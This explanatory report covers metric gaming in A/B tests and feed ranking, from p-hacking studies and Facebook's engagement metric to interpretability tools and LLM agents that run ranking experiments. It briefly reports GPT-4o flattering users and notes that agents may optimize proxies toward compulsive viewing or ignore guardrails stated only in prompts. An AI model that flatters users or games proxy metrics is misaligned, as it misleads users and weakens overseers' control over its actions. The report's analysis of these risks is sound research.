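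Two large studies of commercial A/B tests disagree about how often experimenters stop a test once its result looks favorable. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, analyzed 2,101 experiments with daily records of what the experimenters could see. About 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. In those tests, stopping this way raised the share of discoveries that were false from 33% to 40%. Most of the false discoveries would have occurred anyway, because about 75% of the effects were truly zero.

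*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 experiments by 242 companies. If people stopped their tests as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, unusually many final p-values would lie just under that threshold. The researchers found essentially no such cluster, either for each company's target metric or among more than 16,000 p-values for all metrics. Their simulations suggested that they would have detected even a modest amount of p-hacking.

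The software may explain part of the disagreement. An earlier version of the second study, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), describes a dashboard that marked the target metric with a badge, so everyone could see which metric the company had chosen before the test. But it also changed a metric's status from "pending" to "actionable" when its p-value fell below 0.05, which should have encouraged early stopping. The studies also cover different periods. The first study's tests date from 2014, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Marketers Are Doing Wrong in Data Analytics*, while the second covers 2014 to 2017.

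Incentives probably matter as well. An online shop that acts on a false win loses money, but an employee rewarded for the number of wins may not care, especially if managers rarely check. Both studies cover companies that used another firm's testing software, so they provide little evidence about ranking teams at large platforms. Teams at Amazon ran fewer and more precise tests after managers began to judge the teams by shrunken estimates, which suggests that ranking teams at large platforms respond to incentives too.

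A high rate of false wins doesn't prove that anyone selected favorable results. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 experiments and estimated that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false positives, mainly because about 70% of the effects tested were zero.

### Teams that move a surrogate directly

A team can choose its metric in advance, run a sound test and still game the metric. A specialist at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues documented gave an example. In past experiments, changes that raised engagement at 7 days also tended to raise it at 60 days, so a company might use 7-day engagement to predict 60-day engagement. A team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending notifications every 7 days.

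Suppose a company's past changes raised use on day 60 by 0.8% for every 1% they raised it on day 7. A notification sent on day 7 raises use that day by 5%, so the company predicts a 4% gain on day 60. But the past changes made the product better, which gave people a reason to come back on day 60 as well. The notification gets people to open the app on the day it arrives, and none arrives on day 60. Some people may also find the notifications annoying and switch them off.

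The team may not have planned this. If it tests notifications at intervals of 3, 5, 7 and 10 days and launches the one with the best 7-day result, the procedure will favour the 7-day interval.

### Publishers and Facebook's 2018 metric

In January 2018 Facebook gave its product managers a new goal. They had been trying to show people relevant posts, and now they had to get friends and relatives to interact more. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and other media was worse for well-being than interacting with people. Facebook measured progress with meaningful social interactions (MSI), a metric that gave a like one point and a significant comment 30. Hagey and Horwitz report that a reaction emoji earned five points and that Facebook multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or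 strangers.

A comment could earn 30 points whether it praised or insulted the author. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticized BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier. BuzzFeed struggled to reach people with its posts about self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

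Political parties described the same pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

These accounts come from sources with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, and its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Still, publishers and political parties in several countries described the same response, and Facebook's own data scientists took the complaints seriously and warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

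In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, outside researchers Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,231 US news sites from 2017 to 2020. They found two periods in which the quality of the news people engaged with fell and the gap between liberal and conservative news diets widened. They link these shifts to two updates to Facebook's feed. Engagement rose in the first shift and fell in the second, so lower quality didn't always come with more engagement.

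In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw compared 35 large news outlets before and after Facebook's 2018 update. The gap in engagement between less reliable and more reliable outlets had been stable for months, then jumped in favour of the less reliable ones when the update arrived. Shaw's explanation is that the update showed people more posts from close connections, who tend to agree with them, and that people share dubious stories more readily when they expect agreement. If so, unreliable news would have spread further even if no publisher had changed a headline. Facebook also began to favour trusted news sources at about the same time, which complicates the comparison.

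Evidence that publishers themselves changed therefore comes mainly from the internal reports. A study of US party pages also found a shift that benefited Republican groups, but the shift came towards the end of 2018, months after the update. The researchers told Engadget that they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

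By Facebook's own measures, the update mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Its effect on users' satisfaction is less clear. In repeated surveys that summer, many people told Facebook's data scientists that their feeds had got worse. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites a 2018 comparison with a holdout in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people with a six-month holdout found no difference in well-being, the outcome Zuckerberg had invoked.

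In 2019 Facebook found that foreign administrators, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main way of gaming engagement was to repost copied material that had high engagement rates.

Competition for engagement can also improve content, because people engage with good work as well as with tricks. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can put effort into both. Quality and the use of tricks rise together in the model and in a Twitter dataset. Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the average quality of what people see. In some cases in the model, ranking by engagement serves users worse than recommending posts at random.

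### How a ranking model finds clickbait

A ranking model can promote clickbait even if publishers never change what they write. Suppose engineers train a model to predict clicks and rank stories by its predictions. A city council has changed its bus timetable, and two sites cover the story. These figures are invented:

| Headline | Viewers | Clicks | People who finish the story |
|---|---|---|---|
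| New bus timetable starts Monday | 1,000 | 40 | 30 |
| You won't believe what the council did | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The model correctly predicts click rates of 4% and 10% for the two headlines, so it does well in offline evaluation, and it ranks the second headline first. If clicks are also the success metric, the ranking will also look like an improvement in the A/B test. A more accurate model would only find such headlines more reliably, because the problem is the target the engineers chose.

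In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. Watch time can also mislead. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people may watch addictive videos out of temptation, just as they may reply to a post because it made them angry.

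Many participants in the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* had found that engagement and quality were negatively correlated, especially for political and health content. A 2019 Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system.

This relation is hard to measure from the posts users see. If a feed shows a post only when its combined score for engagement and quality is high, a low-quality post appears only if its predicted engagement is very high. Low quality and high engagement would then be correlated among the posts shown, even if they were unrelated among all posts.

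Removing the ranking doesn't necessarily help. In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the normal ranking also included quality signals, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

### Surveys and quality signals

One defence is to track a metric that the team isn't trying to raise. Surveys in the summer of 2018 could reveal a problem because Facebook was optimizing the feed for interactions, not survey answers. In surveys about particular posts, the company also chooses the users and posts at random, so hyperactive accounts can't dominate the results as they dominate likes and shares.

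Because few people answer surveys, platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But once a platform ranks by predicted answers, they become another proxy that models and publishers can exploit.

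Teams can game surveys too, because answers depend heavily on the wording. People may answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" A company can try different questions until it finds one whose answers support a change it already wanted to make.

Platforms also use signals of quality that are harder for one group to fake. Facebook found in 2020 that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than content engaging a uniform one. When Facebook added a model that predicted dislikes from negative feedback, such as people closing a post, the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But some users report or block posts to hurt opponents, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

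### Changing the weights

A company can reduce the reward for a behaviour by changing a weight in its ranking formula. Facebook's formula counted an "angry" reaction five times as much as a like. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that staff proposed reducing the weight of reactions that year, but that the company dropped the idea at the last moment.

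When Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Their activity didn't change, so the company had gained nothing measurable from the extra weight. Such changes can involve tradeoffs, however. When staff proposed in 2020 to extend a limit on the reshare boost, Zuckerberg wouldn't accept a material loss of MSI.

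Demoting individual posts can fail when their scores are very high. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

Publishers can also adapt to a new rule. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists a feed update on December 18, 2017 against "engagement bait", such as posts that beg for likes. Facebook announced the MSI update 24 days later. A publisher could follow the rule against begging and still collect comments by starting an argument.

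### Audits, fresh experiments and blended metrics

Repeating past tests exposes wins that came from luck or from picking favorable results. Mudd and colleagues say that large-scale replication would overcome the winner's curse but is prohibitively expensive. Kessler used a cheaper audit at Amazon, correcting the combined estimate instead of repeating the tests. *MUSE* (2025) describes another correction, which Lee and Shen proposed in 2018.

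Neither kind of audit detects that a real gain is in the wrong metric. If a company repeated the test of notifications every 7 days, it would find the same rise on day 7. It has to measure the effect on day 60, in either a long experiment or a holdout.

Long experiments also show when a proxy has gone out of date, and the company then needs new ones that include the changes teams are making now. But teams usually end a test early if the result is very good, so a change that games the proxy may launch after two weeks and never be included in the long-term data that would expose it.

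A blend of the proxy and the north star metric limits how much a team can gain by raising the proxy alone. Chou applied this method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions. The north star was plays, and the proxy was clicks, which come before plays. About 60% of the versions significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays. The best blend put 48% of the weight on plays with 5 million users per group, the median size, and about 90% with 25 million. Below about 2 million, it put all the weight on clicks, so a blend gives small tests no protection against gaming.

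The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size in the data. But Chou estimated the weights from past tests, in which effects on clicks and plays were closely related. If teams learned to raise clicks without raising plays, the weight on clicks would be too high until Netflix re-estimated it.

### When an imperfect metric is still useful

Companies can reply that the alternative to an imperfect metric is often someone's opinion, which may be worse. Engineers' ideas have low success rates in live tests, which supports this argument. An imperfect metric can even be better than the north star. In Chou's analysis, launching changes based on clicks alone produced more plays than launching them based on plays alone at every size observed, because the measurements of plays were so noisy.

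Experienced people can judge some changes well, though. Before the first results of the repeated rounded-button tests arrived, Kohavi and colleagues asked practitioners how much the change would raise clicks. The median guess among 87 people who had worked on more than ten tests was 0.1%, far closer to the later results than the published gain of 55%. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but such predictions could serve as a simple check. If a result is many times larger than experienced staff predicted, the team should look for a fault or a trick before accepting it.

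Relying on a proxy is most justified when a new change resembles past ones and the company has checked the proxy against their long-term results. Netflix's 200 personalization tests met both conditions, and their short-term and long-term results mostly agreed. Relying on a proxy is much less justified for changes to content quality, where reversals are more common, and for changes designed to raise the proxy itself. Reviewers can often spot changes designed to raise the proxy by asking how they raised the number. For example, a notification on day 7 gives people no reason to return on day 60, while better recommendations might plausibly bring them back.

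## What test results say about the model itself

Suppose a new ranking model has passed its test, guardrails and launch review, and nobody has gamed a metric. The team then knows roughly how much the model changed certain averages, compared with the old model, among the people who visited during the test. The team doesn't know what function the model computes, because many different functions could have produced the same averages.

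Because a test compares two versions, it can't reveal a fault that both share. If the old and new models rank posts in Amharic equally badly, the test will find no difference between the two groups of users. The result also depends on when the test runs. A test during a quiet fortnight offers little evidence about how the model will rank posts on the night of a disputed election. Companies also keep retraining their models on new data, so the parameters that passed the test may no longer be in use a month later.

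### The rule of three

Even for the inputs that did occur, a clean record allows for some harm. Suppose a team observes n users and the model does something dangerous to none of them. If the true chance is p per user, and users are independent, the probability of seeing no case is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The highest rate still compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is therefore:

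p = 3/n

If a million trials produce no bad case, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, by what statisticians call the rule of three. On a service with a billion users, that is 3,000 people. To lower that limit to 30 people, the team would have to observe 100 million users without a bad case.

The rule assumes the team recognises every bad case. If its classifier catches only one in five, the limit rises to 15 per million, or 15,000 people. The rule also assumes future inputs will resemble the tested ones. For a kind of input that never occurred in the test, n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

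### Facebook's uncapped scores

Facebook halved the scores of harmful posts, but this failed for the few posts with enormous scores. Halving a post's score moves it below another post only if the other post's score is more than half as high, and Facebook's scores had no upper limit. A Facebook data scientist found this flaw in 2019, and news reports based on leaked documents described it in October 2021.

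A launch test could easily approve such a demotion. Suppose Facebook halves the scores of 1,000 harmful posts. 990 of them have ordinary scores and fall from 1,000 views each to 100. The other ten have scores so high that they keep their 20,000 views each. Total views of harmful posts fall by 75%, from 1.19 million to 299,000, which looks like a success. But the ten most-viewed posts have lost no views and now account for two-thirds of those that remain.

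Anyone who sorted the posts by score would see the problem at once. A test compares group averages, which hide the few extreme posts. Tests of other changes couldn't reveal the flaw either, because both groups had uncapped scores.

Engineers could find the flaw without understanding a neural network because the score is an ordinary number they can record. They could also fix it with a rule that also holds for future posts. If scores are capped at 1,000 before a demotion halves them, a demoted post can't score more than 500, so it will always rank below any undemoted post that does.

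### Removing parts and watching what moves

Engineers can learn what a component does by removing it and measuring what changes, a method known as ablation. Google used it in 2017 on Navboost, a system that records which results people clicked on for past searches. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, testified about this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Google wanted to know whether Navboost could work with 13 months of clicks instead of 18. It ran an experiment on random traffic, had raters compare results side by side, and then ran a live test that mixed results from both versions in one list and recorded which version's results people clicked on. After these tests, Google reduced the click data to 13 months.

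Engineers can also judge the size of a gain by comparing it with the effect of removing a source of content. According to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower Google's main quality score, which comes from raters, by about half a point. A gain of a tenth of a point would be about a fifth of that size.

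Ablation can mislead when components overlap. If two filters catch the same spam, removing either one changes nothing, and an engineer who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. Nayak said, for example, that Google's DeepRank, a deep-learning system that ranks results by interpreting language, had been taking over more of the work of an older system, RankBrain. An ablation of RankBrain would then show a smaller effect each year, even if RankBrain hadn't changed.

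Teams also look at which intermediate metrics changed. If clicks rise while the time people spend on the pages they click falls, the new model is probably promoting clickbait. But these metrics measure how people responded, so they can suggest an explanation but don't show what the model computed.

### Simulated users

Simulated users can produce inputs that rarely occur in live traffic. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, tested a large production recommender with deliberately crude ones. A "lazy" user always accepts the top recommendation, while another type picks at random. A third type favours some attribute, such as being a dessert, and chooses each item with probability:

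e^(αρ) / (sum of e^(αρ) over all items shown)

ρ is how much of the attribute an item has, and α is the strength of the user's preference for it. Suppose a food app shows ten dishes, two of them desserts, with ρ = 1 for desserts and 0 for the rest. A user with α = 0 picks a dessert 20% of the time, and a user with α = 2 does so 65% of the time. If the app offers more and more desserts even to users with no preference, the recommender is causing the drift. If it does this only for users with a high α, it is amplifying a taste they already had.

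Yao and colleagues used this method to study how strongly recommenders push popular items. The amount of popular content changed considerably over repeated visits and depended on the user's preferences, so measuring one set of recommendations would have missed much of the pattern. They argue that simulated users needn't be realistic, because the purpose is to find bad experiences that are unlikely but possible.

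Newer simulators are designed to be more realistic. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate users, each with a personality, a memory and a daily schedule. They replayed 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, and their simulator tracked the real results more closely than earlier simulators did. They also used it to choose settings for a live recommender. After deployment, the average viewing ratio was 0.589, compared with 0.521 for the original settings and 0.535 for settings chosen by a standard offline metric.

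Individual simulated users are much less accurate than these totals suggest. In *AlignUSER* (2026), from the same research team, the best simulator matched a real person's next action 53% of the time, compared with 8% to 24% for earlier simulators and older language models. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, but they matter when a team is looking for a rare harm. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may miss rare events and sudden changes in taste, and that it sometimes invents facts about rare or new items. They recommend using simulated users only to supplement real ones. Yao's crude simulated users may be more informative for unusual cases.

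### Reading the network

Interpretability researchers try to identify what the numbers inside a network represent, which is hard even for simple recommenders. Matrix factorization, an older method, gives each user and each item a list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products. The arithmetic is simple, but *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the meaning of these numbers as still largely opaque.

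One promising tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a longer list of "features", most of which are zero for any given input. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied it to a small transformer that predicts which film a person will watch next. If x is the layer's output, x̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and h the list of features, training minimizes:

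‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second, with weight λ, pushes most features to zero, so that each active one is more likely to stand for something recognisable. The autoencoder turned the layer's 64 numbers into 2,048 features, with about 102 active at a time.

For each film genre, the researchers found the feature that matched it best. The average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original 64 numbers. The correlation was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime. Other features responded to Japanese animation, films from the 1980s or the *Star Wars* series, although the recommender had never received any description of the films.

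Changing a feature also changed the recommendations. When the researchers turned up the science fiction feature, the share of science fiction rose steadily, and at a very high setting one user's list was entirely science fiction. Moderate changes usually reduced accuracy by less than 10%, but extreme ones could reduce it much more. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used the same kind of tool to find and adjust the features behind a recommender's bias towards popular items.

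These results show that researchers can find and control some of what a recommender has learned. But Klenitskiy's model had only three layers and was trained on public data. Also, a feature that tracks horror films doesn't explain why one horror film ranks above another. A simpler method, which trains a classifier on genre labels, steered the recommendations about as well. The autoencoder's main advantage is that it can find patterns nobody thought to label.

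Explanations can also be wrong. Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, produces some behaviour. They check this by disrupting the rest of the network, but that also changes the signals the circuit receives. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits in language models. The standard score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well above the other in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on how researchers had found the circuits. Ablation in a ranking system can have the same problem, because removing one component may give the others inputs they never normally get.

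### The case for acting on a measured effect

Some practitioners think a company doesn't need to know why a change works if it has measured the change's effect. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues documented, two organisations reported that surrogate indices built from ordinary user data agreed well with long-term results on which changes to launch, even though such indices are probably biased. A company can also test its decision rules on past experiments, as Netflix did, without working out what causes what.

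A good deal of evidence supports this view. Engineers can usually explain why their idea should work, yet most ideas fail in live tests. Requiring an explanation would also rule out models that help users in ways nobody can describe. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* notes that models restricted to readable components often predict less well than unrestricted ones.

A team can repair some faults without understanding them by going back to the old version, but this also removes whatever the new version did well. OpenAI faced this tradeoff when GPT-4o flattered users. If it had understood the cause better, it might have been able to remove the flattery and keep the improvements.

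Explanation also matters when a team applies a result to a new situation. The workshop's specialists distrusted surrogates they couldn't explain and generally doubted that a surrogate would carry over to a different kind of change, although one thought broader criteria could. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling these views by asking how each change affects users. A surrogate learned from one change may suit another that works through the same mechanism, but a team that doesn't know the mechanism can't tell which past experiments are relevant.

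### Why Google kept its search signals hand-built

Google's engineers built almost every search ranking signal except RankBrain and DeepRank by hand, so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The document contains notes of a conversation between Hyung-Jin Kim, a long-serving search engineer, and an expert in the antitrust case over Google Search.

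Hand-crafting can still involve a lot of data. Engineers usually take page content, clicks and raters' labels, and fit a curve to them. A common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose standard form is:

signal = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the measurement, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the midpoint, where the signal equals 0.5. In extreme cases an engineer picks m by hand. If some good pages score badly on a signal, someone can see where they fall on the curve and adjust it. Navboost is even easier to inspect. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, called it "just a big table" of clicks for each search and result, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*.

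The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes how engineers trace a result. Nayak typed in a search and opened an internal tool that listed the top ten links, with each link's total score and its score on each main signal. Google also designs its signals to be monotonic, so raising one signal while the others stay the same always moves the page in the same direction. This holds even for searches that no test has covered, which an A/B test can't guarantee.

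A readable signal can still measure the wrong thing. One early signal of a page's quality was based partly on how many other pages linked to it, and search engines ended up promoting "content farms", large sites full of useless pages built to carry ads. Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response. Facebook's uncapped scores also came from a formula people could read.

Google was more cautious about deep learning. According to a 2019 slide shown at the trial, Google wasn't turning ranking over to the technology entirely because it was "still a black box". Nayak testified that doing so would make search very hard to control. When asked what DeepRank had learned, he said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement". RankBrain adjusted the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results, partly because it was expensive to run. This also limited the damage from a fault, which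 could reorder those results but couldn't bring in an irrelevant page from far down the list.

Google had an interest in presenting its methods this way. Both calls took place while the company was arguing against having to share its data with competitors, and the notes stress how much work its curves had taken and how easily others could copy them. Kim also said that Microsoft's heavier use of machine learning made Bing harder to fix, but this is a competitor's opinion. Still, the 2019 slide, from before the lawsuit, gives a similar reason for caution.

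Google may be able to use learned models and still keep signals that engineers can understand. Nayak said engineers had broken DeepRank's output down into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two sets improved the results. But he also said Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models playing a more prominent role. Whether engineers can still trace a bad result to its cause will depend partly on how much of the new system they can break down in the same way.

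## AI agents that propose and test ranking changes

Until recently, engineers thought of each ranking change, wrote the code, trained the model, started the A/B test and read the results, so the number of engineers limited how many changes a company could try. Language-model agents can now do most of this work. An agent is a program built around a language model that can use tools, such as a training job or a database query, and choose its next step based on the results.

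### How YouTube's system works

YouTube's system has two agents, both built on Google's Gemini models. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents share an "Experiment Journal", which records every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results.

A person first gives the offline agent a research idea, such as finding a better optimizer. The agent runs every day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score trained models. It writes only its changes to the current configuration, because it tended to make errors when it rewrote the whole file.

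The offline agent can work on the optimizer, the architecture or the reward. When it works on the optimizer or architecture, it compares models by their error on held-out validation data, since they all predict the same target. A new reward changes the target, so the errors are no longer comparable. For example, a model that predicts only clicks has a lower error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. So when the agent works on the reward, it searches the logs for patterns, such as longer watch times for videos that people share. It then writes a reward based on those patterns, trains a model, and checks how well the model's predictions match a sign of engagement such as long watches.

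The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates by their predicted performance with real users, trains the top few, assigns traffic to them and collects their live metrics. It stops testing any candidate that falls out of the top group. The live results go into the journal, so the offline agent can avoid the kinds of changes that scored well offline but failed with users. At the end, people review the metrics.

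The online agent's prompt contains the guardrail "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%", which a language model takes into account as it ranks the candidates. The model will usually comply, but the instruction can't guarantee this, whereas a non-inferiority test always gives the same answer for the same data. The wording also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its confidence interval. If a candidate hasn't been tested live, the agent has no measurement to compare with the limit. The human review at the end is therefore an important safeguard.

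The table shows the main launches, with 95% confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics.

| Change | Effect across YouTube | Effect on the part of YouTube tested |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | +0.06% (0.03% to 0.09%) | +0.12% (0.05% to 0.19%) |
| New architecture with gates | +0.06% (0.02% to 0.11%) | +0.14% (0.08% to 0.21%) |
| Refined gates | −0.02% (−0.05% to 0.01%) | +0.12% (0.05% to 0.19%) |
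| New reward function | +0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%) | +0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%) | +0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%) |
| New architecture, second part of YouTube | +0.08% (0.04% to 0.13%) | +1.10% (0.98% to 1.22%) |

The refined gates helped the page tested but had no detectable effect on YouTube as a whole, so they may only have moved activity between pages. Two further changes made training eight times faster with essentially no effect on the metrics. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches that engineers had made by hand in the previous six months, and on the narrower metric they beat 73%.

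The number of experiments rose from 1–10 a week to about 100, and the engineering time for each fell from 1–10 hours to none. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. But running more tests produces more false gains. If a team ran 100 live tests a week of changes that had no effect, two or three would show a significant gain by chance. With five tests a week, a false gain would appear about once every two months.

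### The reward function an agent wrote

The old reward at YouTube had the form (A + B) × C, where each letter stands for a quantity computed from the logs. The agent's version is:

new reward = N × (A + B) × C

N depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Engineers had about a hundred signals to choose from, and Wang and colleagues say people often spend months on unpromising combinations.

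The agent changed part of the model's definition of a good recommendation when it changed the reward. The formula is short, so a reviewer can read and question it. However, the offline evidence for a new reward comes from patterns in engagement logs and measures such as long watches, so it would probably also support a reward that favoured compulsive viewing. Proxies often become unreliable when teams optimize for them, and an agent can search for ways to raise them much faster than a team can.

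The agents also retuned four settings of an existing reward using only live tests, with no offline metric. In two weeks, they found settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

### Who holds authority elsewhere

Other companies divide the work differently. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system for DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. *AgentX* covers the Chinese video app Kuaishou. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improve the ranking of search suggestions at Meta.

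| | Agents | Fixed code | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Propose changes, choose and end live tests | Trains models, computes scores | Supply the idea, review live metrics |
| NetEase | Propose, debate and write changes | Runs training, checks guardrails, updates the baseline | Set objectives, admit changes to live tests, approve launches |
| Kuaishou | Propose and write changes, run and judge live tests | Restricts which settings agents can alter | Approve ideas, review guardrail breaches |
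| Meta search | Propose, write and train changes | Applies a minimum gain, resubmits failed jobs | Set the objective, review the final model, run the live test |

At NetEase, several agents with different specialities propose changes without seeing one another's proposals. They then debate the proposals, and other agents look for flaws. A program sends the best proposal to an agent that may edit only the files named in it. After the changed model is trained, the program computes an offline score and checks the guardrails. It keeps a strong candidate as the new baseline, stores a moderately good one for later, and discards the rest.

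NetEase's records contain 1,586 completed evaluations. Engineers picked some of the candidates for live tests, and nine launch reviews recorded gains. Total time spent on content rose 1.0% to 1.7% in eight of them. Zhang and colleagues at NetEase give no confidence intervals, and the success rate is unknown because they don't say how many candidates failed in live tests.

Kuaishou's agents have more authority. People approve each idea before an agent writes any code, but the agents then start the A/B test and decide whether to keep, extend or discard. They keep a change only if its main effect is statistically significant and above a minimum size, and the guardrails show no unacceptable harm. People review moderate guardrail breaches and can still approve the change if the benefit is large enough.

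In three weeks the agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for launch. This 2.7% success rate is about half the engineers' 5.1%, but each agent worker ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. Eight launches in the main feed raised time spent in the app by a total of 0.561%, or about 0.07% each, compared with about 0.2% per launch implied by the engineers' figures. The agents thus gained more in total, but from smaller improvements, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

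Engineers were no longer the main bottleneck. About 65% of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment was already using the setting they needed to change.

At Meta, the agents completed 1,097 candidate experiments in 31 days and accepted 325. Engineers first had to correct the objective. An earlier version rewarded better prediction of clicks, but many of those clicks were trivial to predict, and offline gains didn't reliably carry over to users. The new objective weights clicks at 30% and later actions, which had tracked live results better, at 70%.

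Engineers then ran an A/B test of the final model, which raised the number of searches by 0.23%, plus or minus 0.15 points. The page also took longer to appear, which worsened a guardrail metric. The agents' objective didn't include speed, so their search did not penalize changes that slowed the page. Li and colleagues describe the launch as trading some speed for more engagement.

A second system at Meta gives people more control. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stops after each stage so that an engineer can approve, change or end the work. Other researchers are giving agents more autonomy. In *A/B Agent* (2026), each round of live tests used 10% of production traffic, with a control group of the same size. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that continually changes a live recommender, measures the effects and uses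 them to adjust its next decisions.

### The KEEP ratchet

NetEase's program adds a successful change to the working code, and later changes have to beat this new baseline. If the change succeeded only by chance, the program now builds on an improvement that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues call this problem the KEEP ratchet, a form of the winner's curse in which each error also affects later experiments.

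Suppose an agent tries 100 worthless changes. Each measured gain is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the system accepts any gain above 1. On a bell curve, 15.9% of results lie above that point, so about 16 changes pass. If φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to the left of a point, the average measured gain of an accepted change is:

φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 1.53

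The log therefore shows 16 improvements and a total gain of about 24 standard deviations, while the true gain is zero.

The result is worse if each change does slight harm, say by lowering the true score by 0.5. A change then passes only if luck adds more than 1.5 to its measured score, which happens for about 7 of the 100. Their measured gains total about 10, but together they lower the true score by more than 3.

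These totals assume that the system measures the baseline again for each comparison. If it keeps the lucky score as the baseline, worthless changes soon stop passing. In the first example, the reported score could then rise only as high as the luckiest of the 100 results, typically about 2.5 standard deviations. But the system may also reject a real improvement, because that improvement would have to beat the lucky score too.

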